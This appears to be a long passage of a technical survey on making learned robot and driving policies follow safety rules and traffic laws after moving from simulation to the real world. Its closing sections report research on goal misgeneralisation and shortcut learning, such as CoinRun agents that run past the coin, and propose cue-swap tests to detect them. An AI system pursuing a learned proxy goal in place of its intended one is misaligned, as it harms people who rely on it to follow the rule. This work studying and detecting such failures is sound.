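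L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. It is large near a cliff edge, where a few centimetres separate a safe path from a fall, and small in an empty car park.

The factor γ/(1 − γ) comes from adding up errors over time. One wrong prediction changes the expected future cost by at most L × D, which is multiplied by γ because the effect begins at the next step. The same error can occur at every later step, and the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). The proof in the appendix gives the same factor.

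With γ = 0.9, L = 2 and D = 0.05, the extra term is 0.9 × 2/0.1 × 0.05 = 0.9. If the simulated cost is 4.5, the real cost can be at most 5.4. The real cost may well be below a budget of 5, but this bound doesn't guarantee it. To guarantee it, the developer would have to lower the simulated cost to 4.1 or improve the simulator until the mismatch is below about 0.028.

The limit is sometimes exact, as in the example with actions A and B. There, L is 10. The mismatch of 0.05 occurs only at the first step, which has a weight of 0.1 in the average, so D is 0.005. The extra term is 9 × 10 × 0.005 = 0.45, and adding it to the simulated cost of 4.95 gives the true cost of 5.4. For long tasks, the limit can become too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, L = 2 and D = 0.05, the extra term would be 9.9.

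The appendix defines L by adding up the changes in all the state variables, but measures the mismatch as a straight-line distance. With n variables, the sum can be up to √n times the distance, so the published constants have to be adjusted to use the same measure before they go into the formula. With a single variable, as in the examples here, the two measures are equal.

### Charging for disagreement between simulators

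The bound suggests a way to train. If the policy pays for the mismatch as well as for violations, and still stays within budget, its real cost must be within budget too. The difficulty is that measuring the mismatch requires data from the real machine. SPiDR, the algorithm that As and colleagues built on the bound, estimates it from how much a set of simulators disagree:

1. The program draws many simulators with random settings, and assigns each one a further group of simulators, the ensemble.
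2. The policy chooses an action, and the main simulator carries it out.
3. Each member of the ensemble predicts the next state from the same starting point and action.
4. The program calculates the variance of the predictions for each state variable and adds the variances together. This is the disagreement, v.
5. It adds λv to the cost of the step, where λ is now a fixed weight for caution and not the solver's price.
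6. A solver of the usual kind then trains the policy to keep the increased cost within the original budget.

Suppose four simulators predict that a car will be at 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1 metres, with speeds of 4.8, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.2 metres per second. The variances are 0.005 and 0.02, which sum to v = 0.025. With λ = 40, the penalty adds 1 to the step's cost, as much as a violation would. The policy therefore learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome depends heavily on the simulator settings, such as fast turns near an obstacle, but can still drive freely where all the simulators agree. Lowering the cost budget instead treats every situation alike. When As and colleagues tried this with the real car, using training budgets of 7.5 and 0, the real costs fell but stayed above the limit.

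SPiDR comes with a theorem that the trained policy will meet its budget in reality. The theorem assumes that some policy can meet the increased cost, that the mismatch is finite, and that the expected future cost changes gradually with the state. It also assumes that the policy pays for the true worst-case mismatch. To replace this with the disagreement v, As and colleagues need further assumptions: the range of possible states is limited, the simulators never agree completely, and both reality and each simulator lie within a distance ε of the average simulator. They can then show that, with high probability,

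worst mismatch ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where n is the size of the ensemble and the C's are numbers that depend on the problem and only weakly on n. A larger ensemble shrinks the last two terms but not the one with ε. The weight λ has to be large enough to cover that term as well, and nobody can read the right value off the simulators, because ε depends on reality.

Simulators' predictions can agree and still be wrong. If none of the simulators models how brakes fade when hot, their predictions for a long descent will agree, and v will be low exactly where the policy should be more cautious. There is some evidence that SPiDR can work despite such omissions. As and colleagues trained a race car in a simulator without tyre forces and tested it in one that included them. Of the four methods they compared, only SPiDR stayed within budget.

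The guarantee also covers only differences in dynamics and assumes that the same cost function applies in simulation and in the real world, so it would not cover a violation caused by sun glare on a bus's red lights.

The developers chose λ partly by testing on the real robots. They start with a large value, run the policy on the robot, and lower λ until the real cost comes close to the budget. If the initial value is large enough, the first deployment can be safe without any real data, but the later, faster policies depend on real trials. Yu and colleagues similarly start by giving full control of the robot to a separate policy for staying upright. They then gradually hand control to the policy that performs the task, allowing at most two unsafe trials along the way.

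Training can also be too cautious. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) criticises SPiDR because its extra cost can hinder learning when the settings vary widely, and notes that SPiDR's training used very limited randomisation. In one navigation task, for example, the training simulators varied only motor gearing and kept mass and damping fixed.

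### Results on real robots

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena, and higher-energy collisions counted more heavily against it. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow commands for speed and direction without moving any joint into the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other. The researchers ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1.

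Both robots met their budgets in simulation with plain domain randomisation but clearly exceeded them in reality. With SPiDR, they met their budgets in reality too. The race car also performed its task better with SPiDR, because driving more slowly kept it from overshooting the goal. The Go1 completed every trial without falling, while with another method, RAMU, it followed the commands in only about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the others. That comparison favours SPiDR, because RAMU was trained without domain randomisation.

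Ten trials can't establish a low failure rate. A robot that falls in one trial out of five would still complete ten in a row about 11 per cent of the time. The Go1 can also meet its budget without following the rule every time, since it may enter the forbidden range at some steps as long as the average total stays below the limit.

He and colleagues ran far more trials. They trained their policy in a simulated arena with eight cylinders, then ran it 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in a laboratory with the same layout.

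| | Simulation (%) | Real robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that reached the goal | 98.3 | 90.0 |
| Trials with a collision | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| "Safety rate", all trials | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| "Safety rate", trials with a collision | 94.4 | 91.0 |

If each trial counts as one encounter with the rule against collisions, the transfer gap is 6.3 percentage points, and collisions were almost five times as frequent on the real robot as in simulation. The simulated figure is imprecise because results varied considerably between training runs, but the real robot collided in 40 of 500 trials (8 per cent), too many to dismiss as bad luck.

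The "safety rate" hardly changed because it measures the share of moments in a trip that pass a check, not how many trips end in a collision. For each moment, a program calculates the range of actions the policy could take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, then tries nine actions from that range. The moment passes if none of them would cause a collision within the next control interval. Most of a trip is uneventful, so a robot can pass at nearly every moment and still hit something. Even in trials that ended in a collision, over 90 per cent of moments passed. The stable rate led He and colleagues to conclude that the robot had kept its safety margins, but the collision count is a better measure of whether the rule transferred. They published no such figures for other methods on the real robot, so the trials don't show whether limiting the worst drives made the gap smaller.

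Tan and colleagues moved their drone policy from the training simulator to a more detailed one that included the drone's flight-control software. Across 100 flights, each flight's deepest intrusion into an obstacle averaged 18.8 millimetres, up from 0.1 in the training simulator, and the worst was 97 millimetres. They then flew ten of the 100 test cases with a real drone and recorded no intrusions. On a separate course with twelve legs, the drone reached every goal but entered an obstacle by 8 centimetres on one leg.

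These flights left out much of what makes obstacle avoidance hard. A motion-capture system in the room helped track the drone, and the policy received the obstacles' exact positions instead of detecting them. The obstacles were virtual cylinders represented by physical objects. A violation was counted only when the drone's centre entered a cylinder, so a rotor could cross the boundary without being counted.

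Differences in caution explain part of the contrast between the three studies. SPiDR penalises a robot for entering situations where its simulators disagree, so its policies keep a safety margin. The drone policy already flew close to the limit in simulation, where the closest 5 per cent of flights cleared the obstacles by less than 2 centimetres. With so little clearance, a flight controller error that would have been harmless with a wider margin could cause a violation. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training to widen the margin.

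The laboratory where the Jackal was tested had the same layout as the simulation, so unfamiliar obstacles can't explain its collisions. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and delays in the robot's movements. The simulator had also modelled a different robot, the TurtleBot3. The gap between simulated and real performance might be larger in a warehouse with unfamiliar shelves, and *Physical AI* similarly warns that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested ones.

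Too few trials can also hide a gap between simulation and the real world. If the Jackal had made only ten trips, it would have had a 43 per cent chance of finishing without a collision despite its 8 per cent collision rate, and the study might have reported perfect transfer. The race car, the Go1 and the drone were tested so few times that their gaps could be as large as the Jackal's. Methods for estimating a gap from few trials can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

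### Ships and the rules of the sea

Staying clear of obstacles is a simple rule with an obvious measure. Ships have to follow the international collision regulations (COLREGs), which also prescribe how to avoid other vessels. For example, two vessels that meet head-on should each turn right, and a vessel that has to give way should slow down and pass behind the other. A ship that always turned left might never hit anything and still break the head-on rule every time it applied.

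*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) trained a simulated vessel that, after about 4,000 training runs, completed its routes and almost never collided. The paper says these figures don't show whether the vessel followed the regulations consistently, so it also examined individual high-risk encounters separately, again in simulation. *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a vessel among artificial obstacles and tested it in a digital copy of the Trondheim Fjord, with traffic based on real ship movements. It describes the results as promising for a real vessel but did not test one.

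Both studies show that a policy can learn manoeuvres that look compliant and repeat them in a new simulated setting. Neither measures compliance at sea, which is needed to calculate the gap between simulation and deployment. That would require recording each encounter, deciding which regulation applied and checking whether the vessel followed it.

### Cars trained in simulation

Simulator-trained policies have driven real cars for several years. *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving* (2019) tested ten policies on a full-size car in nine driving scenarios and reported successful transfer. In *MILER* (2026), a policy drove two different vehicles around a three-kilometre track with hairpin bends, obstacles and patches of gravel and tall grass. Each vehicle completed three laps without human intervention, although the policy had trained with the dimensions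 of only one of them. This is good evidence that the driving skill transferred, but the test covered obstacles and terrain, not traffic rules.

Even when researchers count failures both in simulation and on the road, they may not count the same thing. *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021) tested overtaking policies on a Lexus. It counted a failure in the simulator when two vehicles overlapped, and on the road when the safety driver took control. A careful driver takes over before a collision, which raises the road count even if the policy behaves identically. The researchers also lowered the speed from about 30 to about 15 kilometres an hour for the road test, which probably reduced the road count. The difference between the two counts therefore does not measure the transfer gap.

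Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data*, came closer to testing a traffic rule. At Bosch, they trained a car to drive through roundabouts, where it had to give way to traffic already inside. The driving policy imitated a simple programmed driver in about 3,000 simulated sequences. In ordinary traffic around Renningen, Germany, the real car reached its goal safely in more than nine out of ten drives. In staged, harder situations, with cars ahead or traffic that had priority, about nine out of ten drives needed no intervention. The team used no runtime check, so that the policy's own mistakes would show.

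An intervention rate of about one in ten is a poor measure of how often the car failed to give way. The driver may have stepped in for another reason, such as poor lane-keeping, and some drives may have included several encounters with priority traffic.

Stoll and colleagues found some of the policy's weaknesses only when they tested it on the road. For example, cars in a nearby car park and vehicles of unfamiliar sizes disturbed the policy because the simulator had contained neither. Once the team added these to the training data and the simulated tests, the failures could also appear in simulation. The team repeated this cycle of road tests and corrections until the car drove reliably.

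Simulated results were also misleading for design choices. In an automatic search based on simulated performance, a map four times coarser appeared to be enough for the policy, but on the road the finer map gave a smoother drive and a safer following distance. Adding random errors to the input during training made no measurable difference in the clean simulator, but it made the policy's plans steadier on recorded real data.

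## Learning compliance from recorded human behaviour

Training with penalties requires someone to write each rule as a cost. Recorded driving needs no such formula, and it also shows things that are hard to put into one, such as how early to brake or how much room to leave a cyclist. The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy π to make the drivers' recorded actions, a, more probable given the sensor readings, z. Over the whole dataset it maximises

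sum of log π(a | z)

Training a policy to maximise the total log probability of recorded actions treats legal and illegal actions alike. Suppose that 30 per cent of the recorded drivers passed a stopped school bus and 70 per cent waited, when the policy's inputs were the same. If the policy passes with probability p, its average score per bus is 0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.3. The policy then matches the drivers and illegally passes 30 per cent of buses. Some systems instead always take the most probable action. They would stop at every bus in this example, but would pass every bus on a road where most recorded drivers did.

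A car trained by behaviour cloning can fail to follow a rule because the recorded drivers broke it, because the situations where it applies are rare in the data, because the drivers saw something the car can't, or because small errors carry the car into situations that no recording contains.

### Violations and rare events in the recordings

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely drivers in Waymo's public motion data kept to a three-second gap behind the vehicle in front and to the speed limit. The data cover six American cities in about 100,000 segments of 20 seconds. The gap score is the actual gap divided by the distance the car would travel in three seconds, so a car at 3 metres per second with a gap of 8.5 metres scores 8.5/9, or 0.94. The speed score is the speed limit divided by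 the car's speed. Both scores are capped at 1, which means full compliance.

Average compliance was 0.867 for the three-second gap and 0.967 for the speed limit. Just over half the drivers kept the gap throughout, and a little over 60 per cent strictly complied with the speed limit. These figures are rough. The three-second gap is recommended practice in the United States, not law, and some of the smallest gaps came from errors in the data, where two detected vehicles overlapped. Bogdoll and colleagues also left out cars travelling below 80 per cent of the speed limit, which makes speeding look more common than it was across all traffic.

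In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll expressed German traffic rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic and checked them against recordings from one merging site in Germany and one in China.

| Rule | Unit of counting | Germany (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns where a lane ends | Vehicles | about 1 | over 2 |
| Leave a safe distance to the car behind when changing lanes | Lane changes | about 25 | about 25 |
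| Keep a safe distance to the vehicle in front | Time | about 8 | about 4 |

The lane-change rule applies only at the instant of the change. When Esterle and colleagues divided its violations by the whole recording time, the rate was close to zero, although about one in four lane changes broke the rule. The results also depend on how safe distance is calculated. Esterle and colleagues allowed for a one-second reaction time and found many more violations than an earlier study that left it out. Two busy merging sites can't represent driving in either country, and the Chinese drivers did not have to follow German rules.

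Neither study trained a policy on its recordings, so neither shows how many of these violations a clone would copy. A developer could use a formula to score how well each recording follows the rule, then drop those that break it. Bogdoll and colleagues cite earlier work that rated demonstrations this way, but only in small, self-designed experiments. Dropping every lane change with too short a gap would remove a quarter of the examples, probably including many from dense traffic, where changing lanes is hardest to learn.

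Some of these deviations may also be worth learning. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that people bend rules slightly to keep traffic moving, and that a car that never does so can disturb the flow. This is a reasonable argument for allowing a following distance of 2.8 seconds in a queue, but not for copying drivers who pass a stopped school bus.

Filtering can't help with a rule that hardly ever applies. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 500, trips last 20 minutes and the wait lasts 30 seconds. Then one recorded moment in 20,000 shows a driver obeying the rule. In most of those moments the car is already stationary, and the braking takes perhaps five seconds, or one moment in 120,000. Cloning gives every moment equal weight, so a policy that never brakes for buses scores almost as well as one that does. The developer can repeat the bus recordings during training, but if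 there are only a dozen, the policy may learn to stop only on those dozen streets.

### What the driver saw and the car cannot

A driver may slow down beside a parked lorry because she has heard a child shout behind it. The data available to a car without microphones would show her slowing down for no apparent reason. Researchers call this difference between what the demonstrator and the imitating system can observe an *imitation gap*. It causes harm when the demonstrator's behaviour is not the best choice for a system with less information.

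*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that has to drive in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. The car should slow down, but none of the recorded drivers did, because they could see the road ahead. More recordings of the same kind would not teach the car to slow down. The policy may also link the drivers' actions to something it can see that merely happened at the same time. This can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an unintended aim that fits its training data.

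The first experiment used a maze to isolate the effect of a demonstrator seeing more than its imitator. The demonstrator always knew where the goal was and went straight to it, while the imitator could see only its immediate surroundings. The imitator needed to explore, but none of the demonstrations showed exploration, and behavioural cloning never reached the best score possible with the imitator's limited view. When both had the same view, whether full or limited, cloning reached the best score possible with that view.

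Grislain and colleagues trained driving policies on 152,808 recorded Waymo scenes of about nine seconds and tested them on 44,097 others, using a simulator in which the policy controlled one car. They limited or disturbed what the car could observe, and compared cloning alone with cloning plus a small penalty for every step in which the car overlapped another road user or left the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the car overlapped another road user at least once, and the percentage in which it left the road at least once.

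| What the car could observe | Collision, cloning | Collision, with penalties | Off road, cloning | Off road, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recorded scene | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Own position with random errors of about 3 m | 22.3 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Only objects within 6 m | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Only objects within 4 m | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
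| Only a forward cone of 4 m | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Grislain and colleagues conclude that the imitation gap hinders cloning and that penalties help close it. With penalties, the car braked hard when something entered its view. The human drivers rarely had to brake hard because they had seen it earlier.

The maze results support this explanation better than the driving results do. The cloned car collided in 22 per cent of scenes even with the full view, and the tightest restriction added only 3 percentage points. It left the road less often with a view of four or six metres than with the full one. Penalties also lowered collisions about as much with the full view as with most of the restricted ones. Grislain and colleagues reply that even the full recorded scene lacks things a human perceives, such as traffic sounds. But the penalties also let the policy practise in situations its own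 driving had produced, which could explain the improvement. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and the policies never drove a real car.

### Errors that compound

Suppose a cloned policy steers slightly too far to the left. The car is now 20 centimetres from where drivers usually are, so its next camera image resembles the recordings a little less, and another error becomes more likely. Near a school bus, a car that rolls a metre too far may lose sight of the warning lights, and the recordings contain few drivers in that position to copy.

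The roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how costly this can become. Let ε be the probability of an error at each step, measured in the situations that the human demonstrator visits, and let T be the number of steps, each with a cost of at most 1. The probability of at least one error is then at most Tε. In the worst case, a single error spoils the whole trip, at a cost of up to T. Together this gives

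extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the probability of an error is at most 0.1. An error can spoil at most 100 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most 10. If errors did not compound, each would spoil at most one step, and the expected number would be at most 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the trip quadruples the first bound but only doubles the second. The first bound is generous, because an error at step 60 can spoil only the steps that remain. Allowing for this lowers it to about 5, which still grows with the square of the length. If the car drifts and then steers back, the number will be far lower than 5.

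Training the policy on situations that it reaches itself can reduce this growth. The best-known method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works in rounds:

1. The developer trains a policy by cloning.
2. The policy drives, and the program stores the situations it gets into.
3. An expert states the right action for each of them.
4. The developer adds these examples to the data and trains the policy again.

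The data now include a car 20 centimetres off its line and the steering that brings it back. If an expert could recover from any single error with an extra loss of at most u, the bound becomes uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches. With u = 3 and the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.3 instead of 10. However, DAgger does not solve the imitation gap, because an expert with a clear view would keep telling the car in fog to drive at normal speed.

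Developers can't ask recorded drivers what they would do in new situations, so they often use closed-loop imitation instead. The simulator starts from a recorded moment and lets the policy drive for several seconds. The algorithm measures the distance between the simulated car and the recorded one at each step, and traces later deviations back to the earlier steering that caused them.

In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023), Zhang, Tu and colleagues compared cloning with closed-loop imitation by training the same network with each method on the same 465 recordings of motorway traffic, each 20 seconds long. Each policy controlled all the vehicles in a scene. On 115 other recordings, 58.7 per cent of vehicles left the road and 22.1 per cent collided under cloning, compared with 2.5 and 0.9 per cent under closed-loop imitation. However, the cloned vehicles were slightly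 closer to the human drivers' positions after five seconds (4.5 metres away on average, against 5.0), so a comparison based on position alone would have ranked the worse policy first. The study used the plainest form of cloning, without the common precaution of adding artificially disturbed examples to the data.

### High open-loop scores and poor closed-loop driving

Like training by cloning, an open-loop test never lets the car's errors build up. Some driving policies reach near-human scores in such tests but drive badly in a closed loop. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) traces the difference to two sources.

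The first is a change in the camera images. Most of the tested policies had learned from real photographs, but the closed-loop simulator generates its own images. To isolate this effect, Zhao and colleagues changed the images but kept the car on its recorded path. The planned paths became much worse. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by training a separate network to convert the policy's internal features for one kind of image into those for the other.

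The second source, which they consider the main one, is that the policies face a different task from the one they trained for. In training, a policy plans about four seconds ahead and is scored on the whole plan, as if the car would carry it out unchanged while other road users kept to their recorded paths. In a closed loop, the car follows only the start of each plan before making a new one. Other vehicles may react to it, and the effects of its earlier errors remain. Open-loop scores predicted closed-loop scores in simulated drives of 4 seconds, but the correlation fell sharply in drives of 8, 12 and 16 seconds. These correlations are based on only five policies.

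The closed-loop driving score is the share of the route completed times an average score for safety and driving quality. The table shows some results from 421 difficult scenes, each simulated for eight seconds with the other vehicles following their recorded paths.

| Driver | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Stayed on the drivable area (%) | Obeyed traffic lights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
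| Human recording | 91.1 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| OpenPilot | 64.8 | 82.2 | 94.3 | 98.9 |
| RAP | 52.1 | 70.7 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 | 61.3 | 81.5 | 98.8 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 | 45.9 | 79.8 | 98.8 |

DiffusionDriveV2 further trains DiffusionDrive with rewards based on open-loop scores. Its open-loop result improved, but its closed-loop result fell by more than 13 points.

All four policies score slightly higher than the human recording in the traffic-light column, but this is weak evidence that they obey red lights. The score averages over all moments, most of which involve no red light, and a car that completes less than half of its route may never reach the junction. The study does not report a violation rate per red light, which would show how well the policies comply.

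Zhao and colleagues then corrected the policies without retraining them. Their program converts the image features, rescores the policy's candidate plans over the next few seconds, rejects any that would break a hard constraint such as stopping at a red light, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. In traffic that reacts to the car, RAP's score rose from 60.0 to 79.1 and DiffusionDrive's from 45.3 to 62.7. When other vehicles deliberately created danger, RAP's score rose from 51.8 to 65.9.

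These gains are evidence for runtime checks more than for better learning. The program relies on having accurate maps and the speeds of nearby vehicles, and it chooses plans by largely the same criteria used to grade them in the test. The whole study also took place in simulation. Most of the policies had trained on real photographs, so the change to simulated images may have lowered their scores in a way that a real road would not. The mismatch between planning and driving would remain on a real road, but its size there is unknown.

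### Adding penalties to imitation

Closed-loop imitation teaches a car to recover from its own errors, but the recordings still contain few emergencies. Reinforcing Traffic Rules, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, adds two things: penalties for infractions and artificial scenes in which infractions are likely. Its goal is to

minimise the difference from human driving, subject to zero expected infractions

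An infraction here is a collision or leaving the road. As in the constrained training described earlier, the penalty has a weight, λ, but Zhang and colleagues fixed it in advance instead of adjusting it. The trained policy can therefore still commit some infractions if they keep its driving closer to the human recordings.

For the artificial scenes, safety engineers described 25 types of dangerous event, such as a vehicle that suddenly cuts in or brakes hard. A program varied the speeds, positions and timing to produce 333 scenes, 167 for training and 166 for testing. No human had driven in these scenes, so the policy learned only from the penalties. In the recorded scenes, it learned from both the penalties and the human paths. The table gives percentages of vehicles, except for the distance from the human driver after five seconds.

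| Training | Collision, recorded scenes | Off road, recorded scenes | Distance from human (m) | Collision, artificial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 22.1 | 58.7 | 4.5 | 17.0 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Penalties only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 56.9 | 4.3 |
| Cloning with penalties | 3.1 | 1.9 | 47.3 | 4.5 |
| Reinforcing Traffic Rules | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

Vehicles trained only with penalties avoided collisions by slowing down, which left them 57 metres from where a human would have been. Adding cloning hardly changed this, because cloning teaches a vehicle nothing about situations outside the recordings. Reinforcing Traffic Rules kept the low infraction rates of penalty training and stayed almost as close to human driving as closed-loop imitation. Its advantage over penalties alone in the artificial scenes is too small to be reliable, since each figure is uncertain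 by about 1.3 points.

Adding artificial scenes reduced collisions more than extra practice on difficult recordings did. When Zhang and colleagues trained their method on recordings alone, 9.6 per cent of vehicles collided in the artificial test scenes. Giving more weight to the recordings that closed-loop imitation had failed on lowered this to 9.0 per cent, while adding artificial scenes lowered it to 3.6 per cent. That comparison is biased towards the artificial scenes, because the test came from the same 25 types of event. On 84 scenes from 11 new types, however, 5.0 per cent of vehicles collided, against 11.8 per cent with closed-loop imitation. The benefit therefore extended to events that the engineers had not included in training, although the collision rate remained far above that in ordinary traffic.

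Despite its name, the method covered only collisions and leaving the road, which human drivers also try to avoid. With a rule that people often break, the recordings and the penalty pull in opposite directions. Take the cloning example in which 30 per cent of drivers pass the school bus, and subtract a penalty of λ for each pass. The policy now maximises

0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p) − λp

With λ = 1, the best p is about 0.16, and with λ = 10 it is about 0.03. No finite penalty brings it to zero, because the score for copying the drivers who passed falls without limit as p approaches zero. To reach zero, the developer would have to remove those drivers from the data or block the action with a runtime check. In 2026, Smirnova and colleagues avoided the conflict by retraining their planner only on successful drives made with traffic-sign rules enforced.

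Other successors have changed how the policy is trained. Zhao and colleagues single out RoaD as worth scaling up. This 2025 method uses a policy's own simulated drives as demonstrations. Tests of these methods used different scenes and counted different failures, so their figures can't show which methods improve on Reinforcing Traffic Rules, or by how much.

Zhang and colleagues designed their policy to populate simulators with realistic traffic, and it received the exact position of every vehicle instead of camera images. They never put it in a real car, and they tested it against real data only indirectly. They used each method to generate 589 traffic scenes, trained a separate program on them to predict where vehicles would go, and tested that program on real recordings. Its average error was 1.58 metres with scenes from Reinforcing Traffic Rules, 1.75 with closed-loop imitation and 2.44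 with cloning. This suggests that traffic from Reinforcing Traffic Rules moved most like real traffic, but it doesn't measure compliance on the road. Stoll and colleagues tested their roundabout car in real traffic in Germany, but it had learned by imitating a programmed driver, so the results don't show what happens when a policy learns from people who break the rules.

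## Finding out what was learned in place of the rule

A policy can learn the wrong thing even from recordings in which every driver obeys the law. Suppose that all the yellow buses in the training data have their warning signals on, and no other buses do. A policy that stops for yellow buses would then behave identically in training to one that stops for the signals, so both would get the same training score. They would behave differently on the road when, for instance, the camera can detect the flashing lights at dusk but not the colour of the bus.

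Researchers call reliance on such a coincidence *shortcut learning*. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) divides what a robot observes into a causal feature u, here the signals, and a shortcut feature v, here the colour. A policy without the shortcut satisfies

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

This means once the state of the signals, u, is fixed, the colour, v, makes no difference to the probability of any action a. Shortcuts arise when v appears with u in the training data and is easier to learn, even if u is the better guide to the right action. For example, the yellow side of a bus fills a large part of the image, while a warning lamp covers only a few pixels.

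*Goal misgeneralisation* is the narrower case in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. For example, the car with the colour shortcut would still drive smoothly as it passed a stopped bus.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The policy was rewarded only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin at random, the character still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. The reward correctly described the task, but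 during training, going right earned as much as going to the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their policy collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 per cent, so the policy's score is weak evidence that it had even partly learned the goal. The paper promotes a proprietary remedy from the company Aligned AI, but the comparison does not depend on it. Tests of compliance with a traffic rule need a similar baseline, because a car that merely copies the vehicle in front would stop for many school buses on a busy road.

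Langosco and colleagues also tried to define when such behaviour counts as goal-directed. They compare how probable a path is for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is for a device that reacts to what is directly ahead. In a small grid world, paths to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 for agents and 30 for devices. Lower numbers mean more probable paths, so these counted as goal-directed. Paths that wandered at random scored 72 for agents and 69 for devices, so they counted as a failure of skill. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

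By that standard, some reported cases of goal misgeneralisation look more like lost skill. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the term for an agent that gets stuck when its goal or the surrounding lava moves. The agent's policy was a decision tree, so a reader could see the fault in the tree's conditions before any test. A network that processes camera images has no such conditions to read.

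### How much variety prevents it

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an independent replication, spread the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and the policy then also collected coins elsewhere.

Later experiments qualify this. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. With domain randomisation, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of training levels. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in a second game, and about 1 per cent in a third.

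They also prove why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach the true goal. Suppose the cue and the true goal call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels, and each level is worth at most 1 point. A policy that always follows the cue then loses at most α points on average, so training that stops within ε of the best possible score can end with that policy whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if a car meets a school bus on one trip in 500, and the bus's colour and signals disagree at one bus in 100, they disagree on one trip in 50,000. A policy that follows the colour would lose at most 0.002 per cent of the maximum reward.

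The proposed remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best policy for that level. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is outside the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods worked when such levels made up 1 per cent of the total, and some worked with fewer. But a method that only selects among existing levels can't help if none of them separates the cue from the goal. Poor estimates of regret also made one method do worse than plain randomisation in one game. For a traffic rule, the developer would still need a correct penalty for violations in the rare scenes where the cue and the rule differ.

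It is also hard to predict which cue a policy will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour, in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 trained agents on 276 pairs of objects and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The results differ even though both studies used image-processing networks in simple mazes, so they don't give developers a reliable ranking of cues.

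Brown and Young also trained most of their agents on two goals in succession. Preferences learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even for features irrelevant to the second goal. This suggests that further training may not remove a shortcut, although the evidence comes from mazes with twelve kinds of object, which are much simpler than traffic.

### Swapping the cue

A *cue-swap test* can reveal a shortcut before release. The tester first changes the cue but not the rule's condition, for example by painting the simulated bus white and leaving its signals on. The tester then restores the yellow paint and turns the signals off.

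| Yellow bus, signals off | White bus, signals on | What the policy responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Stops | The signals, as the rule requires |
| Stops | Drives on | The colour |
| Stops | Stops | Either the colour or the signals |
| Drives on | Drives on | Only the two together |

A white bus with its signals off serves as a control. If the car stops for that too, it may be stopping for any large vehicle.

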